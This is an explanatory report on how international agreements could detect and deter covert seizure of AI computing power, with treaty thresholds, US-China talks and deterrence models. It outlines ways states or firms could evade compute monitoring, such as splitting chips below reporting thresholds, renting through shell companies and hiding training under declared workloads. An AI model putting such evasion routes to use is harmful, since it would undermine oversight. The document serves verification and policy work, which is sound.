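# Enforcing agreements against the covert seizure of AI computing power

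## What covert seizure of AI compute means, and which agreements would forbid it

Covert seizure of AI compute means gaining control of the computing power ("compute") behind AI models, or of how it is used, while hiding this from those who have a right to know under an agreement or a law. Most of this compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the most capable AI systems by limiting compute. A state or company bound by such an agreement could break it secretly, and the other parties might find out late or never be sure who was responsible. As of early December 2026, no such agreement appears to be in force, so for now draft treaties and national laws, such as the American export controls on AI chips, define what would count as covert seizure.

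### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of the work of training an AI model. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often thousands of them, along with the power supply, cooling and network cables that let them work on a single job. During a training run, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Using the finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips.

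The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A slow cluster can therefore complete a large run if it has enough time. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for a halt to the development of AI smarter than humans, puts the capacity of 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or 990 trillion per chip, in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

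Chips in use run below their rated speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from MIRI's researchers, assumes 50% utilisation when estimating the cost of training. At half the rated speed above, one H100 completes about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. In that time, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 230 H100s, and a run of 10^27 FLOP about 230,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. It also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 10,000 would be about one in two thousand.

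Control over chips gives a good deal of control over AI development, mainly because the other ingredients are much harder to monitor. Anyone can copy software, and people can share ideas in conversation. Chips are expensive and specialised, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Their supply chain is also narrow. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten add that just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

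This control has limits. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a fixed ceiling in FLOP permits more capable models over time. Hardware progress also weakens the control, because the same compute fits into a smaller building. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes graphics chips for ordinary computers from its analysis and leaves open whether enough of them could produce a violation. Scher and colleagues accept the point about algorithms, so their draft restricts some AI research as well as chips.

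### Four routes to covert seizure

An actor covertly seizes compute when it both gains control of compute, or of its use, and hides this from somebody with a right to know. That could be an international monitoring body, a treaty partner, a national regulator or, in a break-in, the owner of the chips. The compute need not be taken from its owner. A state that buys chips honestly and then hides them from inspectors has covertly seized compute, and so has a company that owns every chip it uses but lies about what it uses them for. There are four ways to seize compute covertly, and each requires the actor to hide a different fact.

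In a hidden build-up, the violator conceals the chips themselves. It diverts them from the declared supply, or never declares them, and installs them where inspectors don't know to look. In an example from MIRI, an evader secretly collects thousands of chips, divides them into groups small enough to stay below the reporting threshold, and trains one model across all of them over the internet, so there is no single site to find. If inspectors discover one group, the evader can deny doing anything forbidden.

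Hidden access leaves the chips where they are and conceals the user. Companies routinely rent computing power over a network, and a data centre's owner may know little about a customer beyond the name on the contract. A developer legally barred from using advanced chips could have an associate set up a company in a third country and rent the chips there. The developer's engineers could then log in from home, while the data centre's records would show an ordinary local customer.

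In hidden repurposing, the monitoring body knows where the chips are and who runs them, but the violator conceals what they are being used for. A company might declare that a cluster serves an existing chatbot, then train a new model on it while most customers are asleep. Monitoring under MIRI's draft therefore starts by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

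A covert seizure of AI compute hides who controls it. An intelligence service could break into a foreign cloud company and run its own training job alongside those of paying customers. An employee with administrator rights could do much the same from inside the company, and a government could secretly order the owner to hand over computing capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the failures of an agreement by what happens to the chips. New chips may never enter the monitored system, existing chips may stay hidden from it, or chips inside it may do forbidden work. The first two are forms of hidden build-up, and the third is hidden repurposing. Hidden access and hidden takeover fit these categories less well, because the chips stay where they should be and only the person giving the instructions changes. If that person trains a forbidden model, close monitoring of the workload would still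 detect the run, but it might not reveal who ordered it. Of the eight existing proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only two would require compute providers to check their customers' identities, and only one would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement.

### What falls outside the definition

Open nationalisation is clearly seizure, but it is not covert. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as the far end of a scale. A government begins by demanding information, for instance through mandatory reports on computing clusters. It may then require permission for certain training runs and releases, and later direct computing capacity and claim priority access to hardware. It formally takes over a company only if these measures fall short or a crisis occurs. The essay predicts that American developers will stay in private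 hands under growing state control. It describes the Chinese approach as steering, in which the state allocates compute and gives administrative guidance without needing to own the firms. The scale measures how much control a government has, not whether it took that control openly, and a government could hide a modest step as easily as a large one.

Lawful purchases are also not covert seizure. A company that buys 50,000 chips and declares them as the rules require may alarm its rivals, but it has hidden nothing that anyone had a right to know. Nor is it covert seizure when a state openly stops accepting the limits. MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Openly withdrawing without notice would violate the agreement, but it would not be covert. In practice, a violator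 may seize compute covertly first, then break with the agreement openly once it has built enough in secret to stop fearing the response.

A firm that rents chips where the law is unclear is harder to classify. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. A Chinese firm might have signed a rental contract in a third country a month earlier, through a local reseller. If no rule at that time gave anyone a right to learn who the final user was, the arrangement was merely private.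 After 16 November, whether it is covert depends on whether the new rules cover the contract and whether a firm outside the United States must answer to American regulators. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on the second question.

Using a reseller is some evidence that the firm wished to hide, but that doesn't oblige it to disclose anything. The case stays outside the definition until a rule clearly gives somebody a right to the information. This will not satisfy anyone who fears what the firm is training, which is a reason for drafters to write that right into the agreement. MIRI's draft does so by requiring a report of any training run above the monitoring threshold in a signatory's territory, whoever owns or rents the chips.

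Secret state orders pose a different difficulty because they can be lawful at home. A government might use a classified order, approved by its own courts, to make a private data centre set aside half its chips for a military model. The Cairo Review describes a temporary, government-directed restriction in 2026 on access to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and notes that the full details remain classified or disputed. That restriction concerned access to a model, not the use of chips, but it shows that the public may not be able to learn exactly what a government has directed an AI company to do.

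Whether the order to the data centre is covert seizure again depends on who had a right to know about it. If no agreement binds the state, and the judges or legislators entitled to the information under domestic law have it, the order is secret but not covert seizure. If the state has joined an agreement that lets a monitoring body check what the chips do, the same order is covert seizure. The state cannot defend the order as legal at home, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. The owner of the data centre may have had no choice, which affects who deserves a penalty but not whether the agreement was violated.

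### What the proposed agreements would forbid

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set thresholds for compute. They are MIRI's draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison and adds MIRI's later memory criterion. The conversions into H100s use the 990 trillion FLOP/s given above, and the last column shows how many H100s running at half that speed would reach the training ban's threshold in 100 days.

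| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Ban on clusters above | H100s that reach the training ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | none | about 230 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given | about 2,300 |
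| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | about 230,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | about 230,000 |

The compute thresholds in the training bans differ by a factor of 1,000, so the size of the facility a violator must hide depends on the ban. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's draft and Al Ramiah's proposal, while Miotti and Aguirre would allow it with a licence. Crossing MIRI's threshold within 100 days takes some 230 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, so two or three containers would hold them. Crossing the 10^27 threshold in the same time takes a facility that draws hundreds of megawatts. A stricter ban leaves a wider margin below the dangerous models, wherever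 they begin, but a violation can then be small enough to hide.

Miotti and Aguirre also cap computing speed. At Miotti's cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, a cluster at full rated speed would need more than three years to accumulate 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so a cluster at that cap could reach the same total in under four months. Under a low cap, a violator who wants to finish sooner has to exceed the permitted cluster size long before reaching the forbidden total, so inspectors could find a violation earlier. MIRI's cluster threshold has a similar effect, since 16 H100s at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

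MIRI set its thresholds low on purpose. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The thresholds would therefore ban new training at a scale developers have already passed, though people could keep using current AI systems. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that some 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training of a finished model, matters a good deal for hidden repurposing because somebody who already has a strong model could cross it in 100 days with only about 23 H100s.

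MIRI's draft also sets up an institution to enforce these thresholds. The United States and China form an Executive Council that decides unanimously and can admit further members. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and in an emergency its Director-General can change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. States must move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into facilities that the technical body monitors. They must also let it monitor the chip supply chain, including the factories, and shut down any factory it cannot monitor. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit its code, data and a FLOP estimate, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body can pause the run if it sees something alarming.

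Under other articles, a signatory can request a challenge inspection (a short-notice examination of a suspected site), subject to the Council's approval. A state that receives an inquiry has five days to respond. On credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, signatories may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations. The unanimity rule lets either of the two founding members block the Council, even when that member is the suspect. The draft partly addresses this by committing both countries to run separate verification efforts with their own intelligence services.

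MIRI has already had to fix one of its definitions. The original text covered any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in computing capacity if the chips stood in one place, had connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked on a job together. This already forbade training spread over many small groups, but each group could stay below the threshold and avoid suspicion. The revised text also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total of 16 H100s. Chips with the H100's speed and twice its memory would therefore reach the threshold at eight chips instead of 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training at frontier scale and forces the evader to run five times as many sites. This estimate of its own proposal comes from a simulation that extrapolates published training experiments to larger scales, and MIRI had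 published it only as the summary of a forthcoming report.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China, and during 2026 the two governments began to hold regular talks about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first dialogue just before President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Washington in September. Each side published its own account afterwards. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), beside the Chinese State Council's. The two match closely, and both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence"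 where the Chinese one refers to AI, but this is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent. Neither passage mentions chips, training runs or inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

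The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as carried by Global Times, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control.

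Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It also noted that Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that in late November neither government had explained how the new understanding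 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content, timing or application. The promise is in tension with his earlier statement in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither remark implies a limit on compute. The September texts and the published accounts of Shenzhen contain no such limit, and no binding one appears to have followed by early December.

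The two countries have taken part of one early step on the path that MIRI sketches towards its treaty. That step begins with secure channels between senior officials. Each side also discloses the hardware behind its most consequential AI systems and gives notice of major training runs. The September channel may come to serve as the secure channel between officials. The disclosures would matter more for covert seizure, because each government would for the first time have a declaration from the other that it could check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

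## When a cheater is deterred: gain, timely detection and credible response

A party to a compute agreement will keep to it if it expects to lose by cheating. That expectation depends on how much it would gain from a violation, how likely the other parties are to discover the violation while they can still act, and what they would then do. The calculation below shows how these factors interact and where an agreement would be weak. Its numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the gain from a secret training run.

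### The basic condition

Let G be what the violator gains if nobody disturbs it, and S the penalty it suffers if the other parties act against it. Let q be the chance of timely detection, meaning discovery early enough to take the gain away. Discovery alone costs the violator nothing, so let r be the chance that the others answer it with a response that removes the gain and imposes the penalty. The violator then loses S with probability q × r and keeps G with the remaining probability, 1 − q × r. If honest compliance counts as zero, the expected value of cheating is

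(1 − q × r) × G − q × r × S

Cheating stops paying when this falls below zero, which happens when

q × r > G / (G + S)

Suppose the gain is worth 100 units and the penalty 50. The right-hand side is 100/150, so the combined chance of detection and response has to exceed about 0.67. With a penalty of 400, it has to exceed only 0.20. If the other parties act on only half of the violations they find, no amount of inspection deters cheating when the penalty is 50, because even certain detection gives a combined chance of 0.5. When the penalty is 400, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.40.

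| Penalty, for a gain of 100 | Required q × r | Required q if a response is certain | Required q if r = 0.75 | Required q if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 67% | 89% | impossible |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | impossible |
| 400 | 0.20 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 900 | 0.10 | 10% | 13% | 20% |

Detection and response multiply each other's deterrent effect, so a government that spends heavily on satellites and inspectors but never prepares a response soon reaches a limit on how much it can deter. Much of the technical work on AI agreements deals only with detection. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the discovery of a violation and leave open what response would deter one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise sets enforcement aside, although it considers states that spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

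The value of q also depends on which violation the cheater chooses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a monitoring system's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater will find and exploit that part. If inspectors would catch a hidden build-up of chips 80% of the time but hidden access to rented chips only 15% of the time, q is about 15%, and better satellites would not raise it. This is a simplification, because the route least likely to be detected may cost too much, and a violator might spread small violations over several routes.

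### How long the violator must stay hidden

Inspectors usually have many chances to find a violation, because they search month after month and the violator has to stay hidden until its advantage is secure. If inspectors discover a running violation at a steady rate of 5% a month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−0.05w). That is about 26% if the advantage takes six months to build, 45% if it takes 12, and 70% if it takes 24.

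If the penalty is again 400 and half of all discoveries draw a response, the chance of detection must exceed 40% to deter cheating. Twelve months of exposure is just enough to reach that level, and six months is far too short. The penalty of 50 deters only the 24-month project, even if every discovery draws a response.

The period for timely detection runs from the first step that an inspector could notice, such as a diverted shipment of chips, until no response could take away the gain. Training is only part of this period. At the same monthly rate, inspectors would have a 15% chance of detecting the cheating during a 100-day training run alone.

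*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of AI restraint between two rival countries, uses the same exponential formula. In its worked example, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, even though inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a violation. These figures imply a detection window of about 12 months. The example is encouraging because it suggests that an agreement can deter cheating without near-perfect monitoring.

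Under this detection standard, a country that cheats anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. To hold its chance of success to 10% over the same 12 months, inspectors would have to find violations after about five months on average, six times as fast. An agreement needs this faster standard if a single success would be a catastrophe, because monitoring then has to protect the other countries even when deterrence fails. If they could tolerate one success, the slower standard is enough.

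In the same model, monitoring also has an upper limit, because neither country will accept verification whose burden exceeds its gain from cooperation. Inspection strict enough to deter cheating could therefore be too burdensome for either side to accept. Even if some level of inspection is both effective and acceptable, the two countries may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium in which neither gains by stopping alone.

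### Denial, punishment and the size of the gain

In deterrence by punishment, the violator holds back because it fears the penalty S, which may be sanctions, lost trade or military action after discovery. Deterrence by denial makes the violation less likely to succeed, or less valuable if it does, for instance because the other parties can disable a secret data centre before its training run ends. With a penalty of 50, a measure that cuts the gain from 100 to 25 lowers the required q × r from 0.67 to 0.33. If the gain stayed at 100, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to 200 to have the same effect.

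Punishment also requires that the violator still be vulnerable when the penalty arrives. If a state's secret model can break into rivals' military networks and protect the state's economy from sanctions, the rivals may learn everything a month after training ends and still have no penalty they can impose. Threatening a larger penalty does not help if the gain includes the means of escaping it, but denying the state that gain does, provided the rivals act before the model is finished.

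If the gain from cheating is modest and temporary, a penalty imposed after late discovery can still deter. Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 400, the chance of timely detection is only 10%, and a response to detected cheating is certain. The basic formula then gives cheating an expected value of +50. If half of the violations not detected in time come to light later, and in those cases the violator keeps its gain but suffers the full penalty, the expected value falls to −130. An agreement with slow inspections can therefore deter a violator who expects a lead that others can reverse, but deterring one who expects a decisive lead requires early discovery.

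One of the main disputes behind any compute agreement is therefore whether an AI lead would be decisive. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote MIRI's draft treaty, assumes that a cheater would be seeking superintelligence. It warns that a state may risk a dash for superintelligence if it thinks it can get there before others can stop it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had enough chips of their own and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

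MIRI's researchers also believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. If they are right, the true gain from cheating is hugely negative, and a state that agreed with them would need no inspectors to restrain it. But G in the formula is the gain the violator expects, so MIRI's agreement has to deter the governments that don't accept its argument about extinction.

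The opposing view is that a small lead would be temporary, because rivals would keep developing AI and catch up. Daley builds a proposal on this view in a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, treating it as plausible rather than proven. If neither Washington nor Beijing expects a brief lead to become a lasting monopoly, both may prefer early warning of each other's training runs to having to mount an emergency response. Daley accepts that a large enough lead might last. In that case, the country behind would welcome monitoring, but the country ahead would have little reason to join.

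Whether a cheater is deterred depends partly on the agreement itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers chips with built-in means of proving compliance, addresses the objection that states would be too tempted to defect first. It compares kinds of agreement by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. Members of an agreement that relies on verification could defect suddenly, but if the others found out almost at once, the defector would have to finish something decisive within perhaps a few hours. Faster monitoring would thus shrink the gain from defecting as well as raise the chance of discovery.

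No state is known to have used an AI lead to put itself beyond its rivals' reach, so neither view has been directly tested. Governments that mistakenly expect a lead to be decisive, and prepare for it, will have paid for more monitoring than they needed, but those that count on catching up later may find that they can't. The second mistake would be worse, which favours early detection, as long as both sides can accept the monitoring it requires.

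### What happens after detection

The idea behind r in the formula has a long history in arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless the violator also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider audience in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mainly about how to detect them. Iklé asked them to study how a violator might escape the penalty as carefully as they studied how it might hide.

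Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé's reasons for expecting a weak response. The injured government may be unwilling to risk larger policies already under way over an evasion that has already happened. World opinion is a poor substitute for a government response because people soon forget. Penalties also need public support in the United States and among its allies, so the evidence must seem authoritative and impartial to ordinary people. Economic and political sanctions would impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and Iklé doubted that they would achieve much without military measures behind them.

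He divided those military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, if one side secretly tests weapons, the other resumes testing. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and thought restoration alone was a poor deterrent.

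The formula gives the same result. A purely restorative response takes away the gain but adds no penalty, so S is zero and G/(G + S) equals one. Cheating then remains profitable unless monitoring is certain to detect it. Two governments would be in this position if they planned to answer a secret training run only by resuming their own training. Iklé argued that to deter cheating more effectively, the injured side has to show beforehand that it will accept a double sacrifice, spending more on its own defence and risking sharper military competition.

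Some later cases support his argument. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined four long-running disputes over violations: Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. In three of them, the violator generally cared much more about breaking the rules than the others cared about enforcing them. By 1927 Britain and France had grown tired of enforcing Versailles, and when Hitler openly renounced its military limits in 1935, the Allies only protested.

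The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that the prospect of detection may not be enough to deter a cheater. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing the other way. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because so large a structure was almost certain to be discovered. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders also expected discovery but assumed that they could live with the American reaction. But Washington insisted for six years that they dismantle the radar, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. The threat of that response had not been credible enough in advance to prevent the violation.

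A book about four violations can't show how often deterrence works, because a would-be cheater who is deterred leaves no dispute to study. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. They also find that fear of discovery somewhat restrained both Iraq and 1920s Germany. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), has since made the broader sceptical argument that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The institute's own research includes a counter-example, Krasnoyarsk.

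Koch and colleagues note that their one successful case was the only purely bilateral one. America's allies doubted that the radar mattered much and would probably have let the matter drop if they had been parties to the treaty. Roberts describes a similar problem in agreements with many members. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's, because distant cheating did not threaten them. A compute agreement built around the United States and China would avoid some of this problem, but MIRI's draft would give each of them a veto, which lowers r whenever either is the suspect.

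It may also be harder to keep r high than q. A Cold War study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that a solved technical problem stays solved, while political relations can turn from détente to confrontation almost overnight. Koch and colleagues therefore advise governments to identify likely violations and plan their responses before signing, to make those intentions clear, and to draw only red lines they are willing to enforce.

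### Random inspection

So far q has been fixed, but inspectors choose where and when to look, and a violator tries to guess their choice. The mathematical study of this contest grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and its later uses in auditing and environmental control. It treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test in which the person being tested may be trying to deceive the tester.

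In a simple example, an inspector decides each month whether to visit a data centre, and its operator decides whether to cheat. A visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 unit, and catching a violation in time prevents a loss of 50. The operator gains 100 by cheating unobserved and loses 400 if a visit exposes the cheating. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector never visits, the operator cheats. If the operator always cheats, the inspector always visits, and then the operator complies. Once the operator complies every month, the inspector stops visiting.

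Both sides therefore act at random. The operator neither gains nor loses on average by cheating when the inspector visits 20% of the time, which is again G/(G + S). The inspector is indifferent between visiting and not visiting when it expects cheating 2% of the time, because 2% of 50 equals the visit's cost of 1. Random inspection reduces cheating to 2% but doesn't end it.

A larger penalty does not reduce cheating in this game. If the penalty S rises from 400 to 900, the inspector needs to visit only 10% of the time, so it cuts visits to save money until cheating returns to 2%. Cheating becomes rarer only if visits cost less or the inspector would lose more from a missed violation.

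Some cheating persists because the inspector is free to inspect less often. If the inspector commits in advance to visiting slightly more than 20% of the time, and is known to keep to it, compliance is the operator's better choice every month. Von Stengel finds similarly that, in a game with many periods and a limited number of inspections, an inspector who commits to a randomised strategy can induce legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour.

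The qualification about remaining inspections matters for treaty drafters. If an agreement allows three inspections a year and inspectors use the third in August, the violator knows it is safe from inspection until January. A compute agreement would do better with a permanent inspectorate that visits at random, with a budget and schedule that a government can't quietly cut after a few uneventful years.

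### When monitoring reveals too much

States seldom accept much inspection, even though more inspection should deter more cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors see more than violations. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In their model one state may arm in secret and another watches it. Each period of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability t. The agreement creates a surplus, R, by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and the watching state can use it to reward compliance. Let A be the advantage of being newly armed over being punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the two states can deter secret cheating when

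[p + t × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × A − k

The left-hand side is the reward the cheater expects to lose. The cheater loses it if the project succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the project fails and the other side notices. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. With an advantage of 100, a cost of 2 and a reward of 20, deterring a project with a 10% chance of success per period requires a detection chance of about 33%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required detection chance rises to about 88%. Deterring a cheater who can succeed quickly therefore requires very close monitoring. The penalty in this model is the loss of a benefit, so the benefits an agreement offers its members also help to deter them from cheating. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests one such benefit, access to supervised computing clusters.

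Coe and Vaynman then show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violator gains no more than it would by arming openly without an agreement, because its rival sees the violation at once and responds just as fast. An agreement on AI could therefore be possible even if the prize were decisive, but monitoring would have to be nearly perfect. The result also depends on the monitoring state offering its rival better terms to make up for the power the rival gives up, and a government that expected to win a lasting monopoly might demand very generous terms.

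In practice inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, so the access they give must fall between a minimum and a maximum. The watching state needs enough access to trust the other to comply, but with too much it learns so much that it might prefer to attack or to arm. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible. The problem doesn't arise where each state can see enough from outside, through satellites or spies.

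Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies, where verification needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

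Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman link the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that hid the programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the 2003 invasion followed. Koch and colleagues are more cautious and write that his actual reasons may never be known. If Coe and Vaynman are right, refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating than it appears.

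American and Soviet negotiators got round the problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty used narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

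Daley applies this work to AI compute. The imagined agreement requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size on covered chips, and to let a joint secretariat monitor it. It does not cap AI development. Data centres look promising to monitor because they are large and draw a lot of power. But one cluster may serve a chatbot, a laboratory's unpublished research and an intelligence agency. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and usage records. They could also learn from these how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

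Daley's remedy is filterability, which means that monitoring should separate the proof of compliance from all other information, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Chips that use cryptography to certify how much work they did, without disclosing the work itself, would serve the same purpose for a training run as the factory sensor did for missiles. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether this can be made to work against a determined state.

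AI also makes the problem worse, because software that can pick out a forbidden run from power and network records can infer a laboratory's research schedule from the same data. A government that hands over harmless-looking records today has to consider what a rival's better systems might extract from them in five years. Daley's main claim is that these difficulties reinforce one another. Better analysis catches more cheating but exposes more secrets. Governments then restrict access to protect them, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stronger proof.

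The essay opens with a history that suggests how such a bargain can fail. In 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. A compute agreement could fail in the same way if it covered large declared sites visible from orbit but left out rented and repurposed chips.

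### Violators who do not fit the calculation

The basic condition assumes a single decision-maker who knows the odds and weighs them rationally. Germany in the 1920s had no such decision-maker. Its army worked to evade the limits of Versailles, while the elected politicians, according to Koch and colleagues, either sympathised or were too weak to stop it. The army got most of the benefit, but the penalty would have fallen on the whole country. In such a case, the relevant S is the part of the penalty that the cheaters expect to bear themselves, which may be far smaller than the penalty in the treaty. A secret training programme run by one ministry or company could have the same structure.

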